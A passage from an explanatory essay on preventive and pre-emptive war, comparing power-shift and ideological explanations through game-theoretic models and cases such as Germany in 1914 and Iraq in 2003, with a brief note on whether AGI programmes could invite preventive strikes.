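# Preventive and pre-emptive attack on a rival's new technology: shifting power and fear of ideology as explanations

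## What preventive war is, and the two explanations of it

A preventive attack is an attack on a rival that is not about to attack, launched to stop it from becoming stronger later. For most of history, that strength lay in armies, alliances and railways. Since the Second World War, governments have also considered bombing rivals' programmes to build new technologies, especially nuclear weapons, and have sometimes bombed them. Strategists have begun to ask whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could provoke the same response.

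Suppose a government learns that its neighbour is building a weapon that will make the neighbour much stronger. It may want to destroy the programme because of that added strength, whoever rules next door, or because of who rules there, in which case it would tolerate the same weapon under a friendlier government. The two motives call for different remedies. If growing strength provokes the attack, the rival can make itself safer only by growing more slowly or accepting limits on its programme. A rival whose principles frighten its neighbours might do better to moderate those principles, or at least stop preaching them abroad.

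### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

In *Preventive War*, the political scientist Jack Levy defines preventive war narrowly, as a military response to an adverse shift in relative military power. A pre-emptive attacker believes that the rival is about to strike and expects to fare better by striking first. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, describes pre-emption as wanting to strike first rather than second, and prevention as wanting to fight sooner rather than later. Levy observes that pre-emptive attackers do not want a war but think they can no longer avoid one. Preventive attackers want a war soon, to avoid fighting later on worse terms, though they may still prefer that the other side start it. In 1914 German leaders wanted a war to block Russia's rise, yet insisted on letting Russia mobilise first.

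Levy distinguishes preventive war from the preventive strike, a limited attack on particular facilities that leaves the rival's government and most of its army alone. A strike can grow into a war if the target fights back, and an attacker has to consider that risk beforehand. Reiter (2006), in *Preventive War and Its Alternatives*, contrasts such strikes with attacks that aim to overthrow the regime. An attacker that overthrows the regime does not need to know where every facility is, and it stops a persistent ruler from rebuilding. But overthrow costs far more, and observers can infer little about the attacker's motive from it, since it removes the programme and the regime together.

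Under international law, as RAND summarises it, a truly pre-emptive attack counts as self-defence, but a preventive one usually does not. The lawfulness of an attack therefore depends largely on whether the enemy attack it was meant to stop was imminent.

An attacker's own label is poor evidence of whether an attack was pre-emptive or preventive. When US forces invaded Iraq in March 2003, President George W. Bush called the invasion pre-emption, and his critics called it preventive war. According to RAND, it would have been pre-emptive only if Iraq had looked ready to launch an attack that the United States could not have pre-empted later. Silverstone (2016) writes in *Haunted by the Preventive War Paradox* that advocates of preventive war have universally claimed self-defence, although they are by definition proposing to start a war without an immediate threat.

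*Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a report for the Pentagon's in-house strategy office, the Office of Net Assessment, defends blurring the line between preventive and pre-emptive war on the grounds that a prudent leader reasons from the worst case. To a leader who is sure that war will come within the decade, a rival that rearms in breach of a treaty, or seeks weapons of mass destruction, may look like an attack already under way. RAND offers a counterargument. The further off an attack is, the more can happen to avert it, and the less a state loses by waiting, because it can still pre-empt later if things get worse. This argument fails only when the chance to act is about to disappear. RAND counts Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi reactor among these borderline cases, because the threat was distant but Israel believed it would soon lose the chance to stop it.

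Truly pre-emptive wars are very rare. Dan Reiter's *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995) examined the 67 interstate wars of 1816 to 1980 and found only three: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War, and the Six-Day War of 1967, which Israel opened by attacking Egypt. RAND regards only the Six-Day War as unambiguous. The First World War is a mixed case, since German leaders feared both acting too late that summer and how strong the Russian army would be by 1917.

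Preventive wars are more common than pre-emptive ones, but estimates of how much more common vary. RAND lists eight wars between major powers since 1792 in which one side saw a chance to prevent its own relative decline, among them Prussia against Austria in 1866 and Japan against Russia in 1904. Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, took all 79 major interstate wars from 1816 to 1997 and estimated that 19 to 33 per cent were pre-emptive or preventive, with 29 per cent as his best estimate. He used databases that record which state attacked first and which state wanted to overturn the status quo, rather than examining the motives for each war. He counted a war as pre-emptive or preventive when a state content with the status quo attacked one that wanted to overturn it. He could not separate the two kinds because the databases don't record how imminent the threat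 was. His rule also counts the American war in Vietnam, which he concedes is odd.

In Lindley's fifteen clearest cases, the attackers held on average only 45 per cent of the two sides' combined capabilities, which he takes as a sign of desperation. Levy would expect preventive attackers to be stronger, because the preventive motive grows with the chance of winning now, and weaker states rarely act on it. Lindley's share is therefore probably a better measure of how often contented states attack first than of how often wars are preventive.

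### Fear of strength and fear of the regime

Realists, who explain what states do mainly by the distribution of power among them, say that states attack because of a rival's growing strength. In its strongest form, the argument is that a state that expects to decline against a rival also expects to lose bargaining leverage, then to face mounting demands, and perhaps in the end to fight a war it would lose. The rival's present goodwill does little to reassure it, because a rising state cannot make a binding promise not to use its future strength (theorists of bargaining call this a commitment problem). A large enough power shift, meaning an expected change in how well the two states would do in a war against each other, will therefore tempt the declining state to attack, whatever the two regimes are like. Levy writes that "the primary issue is power" and treats the particular quarrels between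 the two states as secondary.

Thucydides gave the oldest version of the power-shift explanation when he traced the Peloponnesian War to the growth of Athens and the fear it caused in Sparta. Germany's fear of Russia in 1914 is a useful modern example because both states were conservative monarchies, and Russia's industry, railways and army reforms alarmed German leaders. RAND points out that they overestimated how fast Russia was developing, but the explanation still holds because a government acts on the shift it expects.

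According to the ideological explanation, a revolutionary regime can frighten neighbouring rulers even while its army is still weak. Such a regime took power by overthrowing the old political order and claims that its principles apply beyond its borders. Its leaders may announce that governments like those of its neighbours should fall, and its example may win over part of the neighbours' population, which is called ideological contagion. In the strongest version of the explanation, which draws on work by the political scientists Stephen Walt and Mark Haas, the principles themselves are the threat, and neighbours may attack even if they expect no shift in power. The Office of Net Assessment report gives the example of the European powers after Napoleon's defeat, which cooperated against dissidents at home to keep revolutionary ideas from returning. The logic of that system also required intervention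 abroad.

The choice of definition can unintentionally settle the dispute between the two explanations. Levy warns against broad definitions, such as Jonathan Renshon's, under which any action to forestall a grave threat to national security counts as preventive, even if the threat is a loss of prestige. Under such a definition, almost any attack on a regime that the attacker disliked would qualify. But Levy's narrow definition excludes attacks on revolutionary regimes whose power is not rising, so anyone who studies only the wars that fit it will miss the cases that the ideological explanation handles best.

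A third possibility, perhaps the most plausible, is that ideology decides which power shifts a state fears. Levy puts the power shift first but leaves room for this, since he expects a preventive response to become more likely as the declining state grows surer that its rival will exploit its new strength, by war or the threat of it. The probability that a state assigns to this is its hostility estimate. If a government's estimate is one in fifty for a friendly neighbour and one in four for a revolutionary one, it will think the same weapon more than twelve times as likely to lead to coercion or war if the revolutionary neighbour gets it, though the power shift is identical. According to RAND, ideology can enter this estimate because nobody has intelligence on what a rival will plan in ten or twenty years. Leaders therefore fall back on general beliefs about what makes states aggressive,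 which may concern the balance of power or particular leaders, ideologies and types of regime.

On this view, a power shift without hostility should not lead to an attack. The United States overtook Britain at the end of the nineteenth century, and Britain did not attack. The case fits, but Britain had other reasons to avoid a war across the Atlantic, and one case is not enough to separate their effect from that of low hostility. Hostility also has sources other than ideology. When Egypt bought Czech arms in 1955, Israeli leaders already thought a second round of war inevitable, and according to Levy that belief strengthened their reasons to attack. The belief could have rested on the war the two states had already fought, regardless of the political beliefs of Egypt's rulers. Evidence that ideology matters would have to show that it raised leaders' estimates of a rival's hostility above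 what old rivalries and territorial quarrels would have produced.

A power shift and a hostile rival together do not guarantee an attack either. Silverstone's main example is Germany in 1875, when France was recovering fast from its defeat five years earlier. General Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the General Staff, calculated that a French army reform would quickly add 144,000 soldiers, and that a war in 1877 would kill 100,000 more Germans than one fought soon. Chancellor Otto von Bismarck did not dispute the military forecast, and he too feared French intentions. But he opposed war because he expected that a victory would unite Russia, Austria and Britain against Germany. On Silverstone's reading, Bismarck believed that security depended on political relations among states as well as on their relative power. His refusal counts against the strong realist claim, but it does not support the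 ideological one, since the likely behaviour of third parties deterred him.

### What a new technology changes

Most power shifts are slow. When a population grows or an economy industrialises, neighbours have decades to adjust. A new technology can instead push a state across a threshold of military power. Levy distinguishes gradual growth, which statistics on armies and economies capture well, from "step-level" increases caused by arms sales or technological breakthroughs. He thinks a limited power shift is most likely to provoke an attack when it crosses such a threshold. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example, but less dramatic technologies can also have this effect. Japan went to war in 1904 partly because the trans-Siberian railway, once complete, would let Russia deploy far more force in East Asia. A rapid shift also leaves the declining state less time to arm, find allies or reach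 a settlement.

Governments can hide a weapons programme more easily than they can hide an army. Reiter notes that US intelligence did not foresee India's nuclear tests of May 1998, and learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only as the Cold War was ending. US intelligence has also overestimated weapons programmes, and in 2003 the United States went to war over Iraqi programmes that no longer existed. Secrecy probably makes ideology matter more, because a government that cannot see what its rival is building has to rely more on its opinion of the regime.

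The decisive work on a new technology may also be concentrated at a few sites. An air strike can quickly destroy a reactor, but it can't stop a rival's economic growth in the same way. Levy argues that whether such a strike is worthwhile depends on how the rival would respond, how far the strike would set the programme back, and how soon the rival could rebuild. If rebuilding would take only a few years, the gain may be too brief to justify the risk. A rival can also spread its programme across more sites. Reiter reports that since 1981 some governments have hardened their facilities, built duplicates and kept locations secret.

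In AI, the threshold strategists mostly have in mind is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, including weapons research and military planning. Developers produce an AI model through a training run, often lasting weeks or months, in which large numbers of specialised chips adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well. The chips sit in data centres, buildings full of computers that need a lot of electricity and cooling. The run produces a file of the adjusted numbers, called the model weights, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model elsewhere. A large data centre is a fixed target, like a reactor, but destroying it does not affect a copy of the weights in another country.

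## How an expected shift in power can make attack pay

Preventive war is hard to explain because two governments that both expect to lose soldiers and money by fighting should be able to find a division of whatever they dispute that leaves each better off than a war would. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that most accounts of preventive war pass over this puzzle. They show that a declining state could gain by fighting now, but not why the rising state, which has good reason to avoid an attack while it is still weak, does not offer enough to prevent one. Fearon's explanation is that the rising state cannot commit itself today to honoring an offer once it is strong, which he calls a commitment problem. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large and how fast a power shift must be for this problem to end in war.

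### The bargain that the rising state cannot keep

Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a good that they can divide in any proportion, such as a territory or control of a trade route. Holding all of it is worth 1 a year. A is declining and B is rising, so A would win a war this year with probability p1, but from next year on with only a lower probability, p2. The winner of a war keeps the whole good forever, and fighting causes A a one-time loss of c.

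Both states value a benefit received next year at d times the same benefit received this year, where d is between 0 and 1. A good worth 1 a year forever is therefore worth 1 + d + d² + …, or 1/(1 − d), today. Each year B proposes a division, and A accepts it or goes to war.

If A attacks now, it can expect p1/(1 − d) − c, its chance of winning times the value of the prize, less the cost of the war. If A waits, the most that B can give it this year is the whole good, worth 1. Next year B will be stronger and will offer A only as much as A could get by fighting then, which is p2/(1 − d) − c. If that figure is negative, A would not fight at all, and B need offer nothing. So A attacks if

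p1/(1 − d) − c > 1 + d · max(0, p2/(1 − d) − c).

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that d = 0.9, p1 = 0.7 and c = 2. The whole good is then worth 10, and attacking now is worth 7 − 2 = 5. The value of waiting depends on how far A's chance of winning will fall.

| A's chance of winning from next year (p2) | Value to A of attacking now | Most that A can get by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (no shift) | 5 | 5.5 |
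| 0.6 | 5 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3.7 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 2.8 |
| 0.2 or less | 5 | 1 |

A does better by attacking once p2 falls below about 0.64. A drop this small from 0.7 is enough because A is patient, the shift is permanent, and all of it happens within a year.

Without a shift, B can keep the peace by giving A half the good every year. That is worth 5 to A, the same as a war, and leaves B with 5 as well. B would do much worse by fighting, since it would win only three times in ten and would have to pay for the war. If p2 is going to fall to 0.4, both states would still prefer the equal split to a war now. But next year a war would be worth only 2 to A, the equivalent of 0.2 a year. B could then cut A's share from 0.5 to 0.2, and A would accept rather than fight. A can work this out in advance, so it can't rely on B's promise of an equal split, even if B is sincere.

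A attacks now because it fears the peace it would have to accept once B is stronger. Fearon stresses that A need not expect B to attack it later. His example is the Gulf War of 1991. If Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have gained great leverage over it because the United States relied on imported oil.

Attack can pay even when A is sure of B's motives. In the model, both states know exactly what the other wants, and both want to avoid the costs of war. B will use its new leverage simply because it has it. The calculation doesn't depend on B's type of government, though it could include an estimate of B's hostility.

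A also has a commitment problem. If it could commit to fighting next year if it received less than half, B would gain no leverage from its growth, and A would have no reason to attack now. But fighting next year would bring A only 2, so B would not believe the threat.

### Cost and speed

A higher cost of war does less to prevent an attack than one might expect, because it also lowers the value of waiting. If c rises from 2 to 3 while p2 is 0.4, the value of attacking now falls from 5 to 4, and the value of waiting falls from 2.8 to 1.9 because A's position in next year's bargaining is weaker. Once the cost passes 4, A would never fight next year, so waiting guarantees it only this year's good. Attacking is still better than waiting until the cost passes 6. The cost of a war that brought nuclear retaliation would presumably be higher than that, so A would not attack. A state building a nuclear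 weapon is therefore most exposed to attack before the weapon works.

The same arithmetic shows how a weapon can shift power without changing either side's chance of winning. Suppose that A would still win next year with probability 0.7, but would suffer damage worth 7 because B would have nuclear weapons by then. A's threat to fight would then be worth nothing. Waiting would be worth 1 to A, while attacking now would be worth 5.

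Powell derives a general condition for how fast power must shift to cause war. Bargaining breaks down when the shift from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two states together would save by not fighting. For very patient states, if B's chance of winning will rise by s and war permanently destroys a fraction f of the disputed good, A attacks when s(1 − f) > f. If war would destroy a fifth of the good, B's chance has to rise by more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half, no shift is large enough. The damage from war deters A more here than in the worked example because it lasts as long as the good does, whereas A lost c only once.

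A slow decline can therefore pass in peace even if a sudden decline of the same size would lead to war. If A's chance of winning in the worked example instead falls from 0.7 to 0.4 over six years, by five percentage points a year, B can keep the peace by giving A 95 per cent of the good in the first year, 90 per cent in the second, and so on down to 70 per cent in the sixth. After that, A will settle for 20 per cent. The whole series is worth 5 to A, the same as a war now. A can rely on these offers because each year it is still strong enough to make B regret withholding that year's share. Economic growth usually shifts power gradually like this, while a first nuclear weapon shifts it suddenly.

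A rising state that sees the danger could also give up some of its new strength. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" as an example of this. A state that gained territory sometimes let its rivals make matching gains, which reduced their reason to attack it. The equivalent for a weapons programme would be limits that the rising state could not quickly reverse.

But handing over a source of strength can create a commitment problem instead of solving one. In 1939 Stalin demanded tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that both wanted to avoid. Fearon adds that such wars can happen only if even the smallest possible concession would change the military balance a great deal. Otherwise the two sides could trade land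 in small pieces and adjust as they went.

### When the rising state chooses to arm

The model so far assumes that B grows stronger whatever anyone decides. That assumption fits growth in population or industry, but leaders choose whether to build nuclear weapons. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro raised this objection in *Known Unknowns* (2014), arguing that most large and rapid power shifts come from military investment. They showed that if the rival can see the investment, the threat of preventive attack is enough to deter it, and there is no war.

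In the earlier example, B has half the good, worth 5, before any shift. If B starts a weapons programme that A can see, A attacks, and B can expect at most 3, minus the costs of the war and the programme. B therefore does not start one, so A's readiness to attack makes war less likely.

This result no longer holds if B can finish the programme unseen. B would then hold half the good this year and 80 per cent from next year on, worth 7.7 altogether, so it would gain from arming as long as the programme cost less than 2.7. A knows that B has this incentive, so it cannot take a lack of evidence as proof that there is no programme.

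Suppose A thinks there is a probability q that B has a secret programme, and B offers A the whole good this year to avert an attack. Waiting is worth 5.5 to A if there is no programme and 2.8 if there is one, or 5.5 − 2.7q on average. Attacking is worth 5, so it is the better choice once q exceeds about 0.19, even though A may then still see an 81% chance that there is no programme. This simplifies Debs and Monteiro's model, in which B's decision to arm and A's decision to attack depend on each other, but it keeps their main point that a rational state may attack without irrefutable evidence that its rival is arming, and so may attack a country that is not.

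They also found that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely they are to hit states that are not arming. The prospect of an attack that works reliably and with few losses probably deters many states from arming, but it also lets the attacker act on weaker suspicion. A state that is not arming has trouble proving it, because inspectors can report only on the places they have visited. Its rulers may also want some other enemy to believe that they are armed. A state would have the same trouble proving that it had no hidden AI project.

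### How estimates set the timing

A state that suspects a programme must also decide when to attack. Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, model a state that watches a rival's nuclear programme but cannot see it clearly. The programme must pass through two stages, and progress in each depends partly on luck. From time to time the watching state learns which stage the programme has reached, and it attacks at once if that is the second. If the programme is still in the first stage, the state can relax and start counting the time again from that point.

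Most of the time the watching state receives no news, and that can itself make it more suspicious. Suppose that each year the programme has a one-in-five chance of completing the first stage and a one-in-ten chance of completing the second. The watching state should then put the probability that the programme has reached the second stage at 18 per cent after one year without news, 43 per cent after three years and 59 per cent after five. At some point the risk of waiting longer outweighs the benefit of another year of peace, and the state attacks on its estimate alone. If the programme was still in the first stage, Bas and Coe call the result a mistaken war.

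The watching state's suspicion that its rival has reached the second stage can stop growing. If that stage is easy, a programme that had reached it would probably have produced a weapon already, and everyone would know. If the programme has a one-in-two chance of completing the second stage each year, the watching state's estimate never rises above 25 per cent.

A larger expected power shift, or smaller expected losses from war, makes the watching state attack sooner and raises the risk of a mistaken war. A large improvement in the rival's ability to build the weapon usually makes it less likely to get one, because the watching state attacks early enough to more than offset the faster progress. Better monitoring generally reduces mistaken wars. But if monitoring is poor to begin with and the watching state is quick to attack, better monitoring can help the rival's programme succeed, because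 most of the extra reports will show the programme still at an early stage, which delays an attack.

These results assume that the two states cannot make a deal to end the programme. In separate work on such deals, Bas and Coe argue that a deal is possible only if damaging conflict would follow without it. They also argue that states are most likely to reach a deal early, while the programme is rudimentary, or late, when it seems close to success. A late deal has to be more generous, so a state that expects to be offered one will refuse an early deal and continue its programme.

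The statistical evidence fits the prediction about timing, but attacks were rare even when a programme seemed close to success. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* summarises Bas and Coe's test on 219 cases for which estimates of a programme's progress existed. In peacetime, preventive attacks occurred in about 6 per cent of cases where observers thought success was less than four years away, and in 1.9 per cent where they thought it was further off. Serious consideration of an attack was more than fourteen times as likely in the near cases. With so few attacks, the difference between the two attack rates may be partly due to chance.

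### Iraq in 2003

Debs and Monteiro use the American invasion of Iraq to illustrate their theory. UN weapons inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, and nobody inspected its facilities for almost four years. According to the main US intelligence estimate of October 2002, Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed. After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991.

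Debs and Monteiro argue that American leaders could have made the mistake while acting rationally. Saddam Hussein had tried to build a bomb before, he might have tried again in secret, and the US government expected to defeat his army quickly and cheaply. Under those conditions, even a moderate suspicion could justify an attack. Saddam added to the suspicion by staying ambiguous about his weapons, partly to deter Iran.

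The cost of deterrence, which Powell also describes as a cause of war, may have contributed to the American decision to invade Iraq in 2003. A state can prefer war to an indefinite stand-off if years of deterrence would cost more than one attempt to remove the threat. By 2003 the United States had spent twelve years containing Iraq with sanctions, air patrols and troops in the Gulf. This motive could apply even if Iraq was not growing stronger.

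The months before the invasion of Iraq fit the theory less well. Inspectors returned in November 2002, and on 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, reported that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. In Bas and Coe's model, such news should lower the watching state's estimate of its rival's progress and lead it to wait, but the United States invaded less than two weeks later.

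Defenders of the theory can reply that Iraq had deceived inspectors before and could have restarted the programme once they left and the troops went home. That worry is reasonable, but it would justify attacking almost any former proliferator, whatever the inspectors reported. Uncertainty explains why the United States could not rule out an Iraqi programme, but it does not fully explain why the US government gave so little weight to the best new evidence it had. Part of the reason is probably what American leaders already believed about Saddam and how the attacks of 11 September 2001 had changed their tolerance of risk.

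### Germany in 1914

In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), the political scientist Dale Copeland argued that the states that started the great wars of modern history were typically dominant militarily but expected a deep decline they could not stop. He distinguished military power, economic power and potential power, which is the population, territory and resources that a state could later turn into strength. In his theory, the most dangerous state has the strongest army but a smaller economy and population than its rival, because it can win now and has little hope of catching up once its rival overtakes it.

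A declining state's incentive to attack also depends on the number of great powers. As Levy explains the argument, a declining state among several great powers can hope to find allies against its rival later, and a war would leave it weaker against the powers that stayed out. Both are reasons to wait, and both are weaker when there are only two great powers.

In 1914 Europe had several great powers, so on Copeland's theory only a clearly superior state should have been willing to start a major war. He thinks Germany was such a state. It had the best army in Europe, but Russia had more than twice its population and was industrialising fast. Levy notes that German generals expected to be able to beat Russia alone for years to come, but worried that by 1917 they might no longer be able to beat Russia and France together. The German foreign minister, Gottlieb von Jagow, reported that Helmuth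 von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff (and nephew of the Moltke who had urged war in 1875), told him in the spring of 1914 that Germany should fight a preventive war while it could still win. Jagow wrote this down only later, but it agrees with what Moltke had said elsewhere.

Fearon uses the case to show how the commitment problem works between real governments. A stronger Russia might never have attacked Germany or Austria-Hungary, but it could have supported the Balkan Slavs more aggressively. Leaders in Berlin and Vienna feared that this would break up Austria-Hungary, which had a large Slav population. Russia would have gained from promising restraint if that prevented an attack. But once Russia's army had grown, Austria-Hungary would have had to tolerate a bolder Russian policy, and Russia would have been tempted to pursue one. Fearon argues that such a promise was so obviously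 unenforceable that it was not worth proposing.

The main dispute is whether German leaders chose a major war or took a risk that led to one by accident. Copeland argues that they chose it, and that Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg steered the July crisis towards war with Russia and took care that Russia would be blamed. The German historian Fritz Fischer had already argued that German leaders wanted war, but he emphasised their ambition to dominate Europe more than their fear of decline.

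Fearon disagrees that preventive logic alone produced the First World War. He points to evidence that German leaders initially hoped Russia would let Austria punish Serbia, which would have given Germany a diplomatic victory without a European war. Fear of Russia's growth made German leaders much more willing to risk that war, but in Fearon's view they were still gambling that Russia would back down.

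Copeland treats Bethmann's messages on the night of 29 July, which urged Vienna to accept mediation, as an effort to look peaceful. Other historians see them as a real, if late, attempt to pull back. The documents don't settle what he intended. Earlier events favour the more cautious view that fear of decline was not enough by itself to cause war. At a meeting with the Kaiser in December 1912, Moltke called war unavoidable and said "the sooner the better", but Germany did not go to war then, although Russia was already growing. The fear had been present for years before the assassination at Sarajevo and Austria's decision to act against Serbia turned it into war.

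Other scholars emphasise the advantage each army expected from striking first. In Fearon's model, a large enough first-strike advantage can also make peace unenforceable, because each side would always gain by attacking without warning. He doubts that this explains much about 1914. The powers had lived in peace with the same weapons before that summer, and military leaders' fear of striking second became important only late in the crisis. The shift in power expected by 1917 better explains why German leaders accepted the risk when they did.

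### Why most power shifts pass without war

States rise and fall all the time, and their neighbours rarely attack them for it, so critics can fairly ask why there are so few preventive wars if shifting power causes them. To show how common the motive is, Fearon cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who wrote that "every war between the Great Powers" from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Taylor's claim is consistent with only a small share of power shifts leading to war, because he started from wars and looked back for the motive.

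The model also explains why many shifts in power don't lead to war. Many are too slow, as in the six-year example, or too small compared with the losses from fighting. Others never happen because the threat of attack deters them. Because these successes leave little trace in the record, preventive threats look less important than they are. Levy adds that a declining state may be able to arm, find allies or revive its economy instead of attacking. It may also expect the decline to reverse. In the mid-1930s the British government believed that Germany's advantage would be temporary, and this belief was critical to its decision to appease Hitler.

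Politicians also tend to be less patient than state A. An elected leader suffers the political damage from a war now but can leave the consequences of delay to a successor. In the worked example, lowering the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.5 cuts the value of the whole good from 10 to 2, which is no more than the losses from the war, so attack makes no sense. But Levy cites psychological research suggesting that people take greater risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain, and discount future losses less than future gains. A leader who sees decline as a loss may therefore attack despite poor odds, as Japan's leaders did in 1941.

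These replies save the theory but make it hard to test. Nobody can observe p2 or the losses a government expected from a war, so a defender can explain any peaceful shift afterwards by saying that it was too slow or that the expected losses were too high. A single number for A's chance of winning also leaves out differences in what leaders feared. In the 1930s France feared the German army and Britain feared German bombers, while Japan in 1941 worried most about its shortage of resources. A fair test needs evidence of what leaders expected at the time and must include the shifts they chose to tolerate. Even Levy says he can think of no case in which the preventive motive was sufficient by itself.

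Britain's path to war in 1939 suggests that an explanation based on shifting power may also have to include what a government believes about its rival's aims. German power had been growing quickly for years, and Britain had answered with concessions. In 1938 Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the Foreign Office, still thought that Hitler's aims might be limited. By late August 1939 the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, was writing of Hitler's demand for land in the east, "I confess that I don't see any way of accommodating him." Between those two dates, British leaders had learned more about Hitler's aims than about Germany's strength. Powell uses the episode to show that better information can bring war closer if a government learns that it faces an opponent it would rather fight than satisfy.

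## How a revolutionary regime comes to be feared and attacked

A revolution next door can convince a government within months that no concession will satisfy its neighbour, even if the two countries had no serious quarrel before. British ministers took years to reach a similar conclusion about Hitler. A revolution can also make rulers afraid of their own subjects and leave both sides unsure who would win a war. These effects usually occur together, but each gives a government a different reason to attack.

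### Fear of revolution at home

A successful revolution shows discontented people in other countries that a government that looks strong can fall, and it gives them a programme to copy. The new regime may also send them money, weapons or propaganda. A ruler who fears an uprising can respond with repression or reform without going to war. Attacking the new regime becomes attractive when the ruler believes the unrest will last as long as that regime survives as an example.

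Nelson argues in *Revolutionary Waves* that this fear of contagion depends less on what the revolutionary state does than on the opposition a ruler already faces. Rulers are afraid when a sizeable movement at home shares the revolution's politics. They then turn against the revolutionary state and side with other threatened governments, sometimes against their own geopolitical interests. This would explain why Louis XVI of France, who faced no serious republican movement, could support the American rebels in 1778. Austria, by contrast, ruled restless Italian provinces, and in 1821 it sent an army to crush a constitutional revolution in Naples.

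If Nelson is right, a revolutionary regime can do little to calm a vulnerable neighbour, because the neighbour would fear its example even if it stopped promoting its ideology abroad. Fear of contagion is also a reason to overthrow the regime rather than to bomb a particular facility. It could not by itself explain a strike on Iran's nuclear programme, for instance, because such a strike would leave the Islamic Republic in place.

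Scholars disagree about how well founded the fear of revolution spreading is. Stephen Walt told The University of Chicago Magazine (*The Road to War*, 1996) that armies can spread revolution but subversive movements seldom do. Nouri objects in a master's thesis, *Revolution and International Tension* (2019), that revolutions came in waves in 1820, 1830, 1848, after 1917 and in the Arab Spring. Both have a point, since most of the European uprisings of 1848 and 1919 broke out quickly and then failed. Rulers cannot know in advance whether foreign sympathisers are, in Walt's words, "the tip of the iceberg, or just an isolated bunch of fanatics".

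### Reading a rival's aims from its principles

In *The Ideological Origins of Great Power Politics, 1789–1989* (2005), Mark Haas argues that leaders see a foreign government as more threatening the more its principles differ from their own. He calls this difference ideological distance. He defines ideology as leaders' preferences for how to order the political world, for example as a monarchy or a republic, or under secular or religious law.

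Haas (2012), in *Ideologies and International Relations*, explains how ideological distance leads to hostility. Leaders who see a wide ideological gap with a rival assume the worst about its intentions and come to believe that conflict is inevitable in the long run, so they regard any present friendliness as temporary. They also fear that the rival's success will encourage its sympathisers in their own country, and that the rival will help those sympathisers. Both fears give leaders a reason to change the rival's regime, by force if necessary, because they expect a government with principles like their own to be friendly.

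Such leaders can rationally give good behaviour little weight. Suppose a government thinks a new regime is equally likely to be hostile or harmless. It also thinks a hostile regime would have a 90 per cent chance of keeping quiet while it was weak, and a harmless one would certainly keep quiet. If the regime keeps quiet, the government should lower its estimate of the chance that the regime is hostile only from 50 to about 47 per cent.

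Haas's theory explains whom leaders fear better than it explains when they attack, because belief in an inevitable conflict does not by itself account for the timing. A government that infers a rival is hostile has more reason to attack preventively if the rival is growing stronger, but it can wait if the balance of power is steady.

Haas tested the theory on five periods:

- the great powers' relations with revolutionary France in the 1790s;
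- the Concert of Europe, from 1815 to 1848;
- the approach of the Second World War in the 1930s;
- the alliance between the Soviet Union and communist China from 1949 to 1960;
- the end of the Cold War, from 1985 to 1991.

The last period best separates ideology from power. Haas argues that Western leaders feared the Soviet Union less as Mikhail Gorbachev liberalised it, even though it still had its nuclear arsenal and a huge army. But Gorbachev was also making large military concessions, so Western leaders had other reasons to fear it less.

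The political scientist John Owen places such rivalries within longer struggles that cross borders. Catholics fought Protestants in early modern Europe, monarchists fought republicans after 1789, and communists, fascists and liberals fought one another in the twentieth century. In such a struggle, political elites in many countries divide into the same camps. Governments can therefore gain or lose an ally when another country's regime changes, which gives them a reason to intervene. Haas cites Owen's finding that since 1500 states have used force more than 200 times to change or preserve another country's ideological principles or institutions. The total includes interventions to protect friendly governments, so it does not show how often states attacked revolutionary regimes, let alone how often they did so preventively.

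### Misjudgement after an upheaval

Walt is a realist, but he departs from Kenneth Waltz's version of realism, which the introduction to *Revolution and War* describes as playing down domestic politics and ideology. In Walt's view, states respond to threat rather than to power alone. They judge how threatening another state is by its strength, location, ability to attack and apparent intentions. A revolution can change several of these at once.

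Walt argues in *Revolution and War*, a 1992 article and later a book of the same title, that a revolution changes the balance of power and makes it harder to measure, because nobody knows how well the new army will fight. It also leads both sides to exaggerate each other's hostility. The revolutionaries often come to power believing that foreign governments are bound to attack them, while exiles tell those governments that the new regime is aggressive and unpopular. The old regime's diplomats have usually gone, so each side has fewer ways to correct its mistakes about the other.

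Finally, each side overestimates both its own vulnerability and the other's. If a revolution can spread by example, the new regime looks dangerous even without a strong army. If foreign troops can easily topple it, attacking it seems to carry little risk. The revolutionaries reason similarly about foreign monarchs, whose subjects they expect to rise up in support of the revolution. Walt (1996) writes in *Revolution and War* that each state sees the other as both "a looming danger and a vulnerable adversary". He thinks both beliefs are usually wrong, because revolutions are harder to export and harder to reverse than either side expects.

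A revolution can also create an ordinary power shift. If the army loses its officers, the country is weak until the army recovers, so a neighbour has a temporary advantage. As in the earlier worked example, that can be reason enough for the neighbour to attack, whatever the revolutionaries believe. A war that follows a revolution is therefore not necessarily about ideology.

Walt and Haas both think that revolutionary principles make war more likely. In Walt's account, they do so mainly by distorting estimates of power and intentions, so better information would remove much of the danger. In Haas's account, even two well-informed governments could threaten each other, because the success of one would weaken the other's claim to rule. *Beyond Power Politics* reports a criticism by the political scientist Michael Barnett that theories like Walt's largely reduce threat to power. That seems too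 harsh for Walt's work on revolutions, which gives perceived intentions a large role, although it still treats ideology as secondary to the search for security.

### France in 1792

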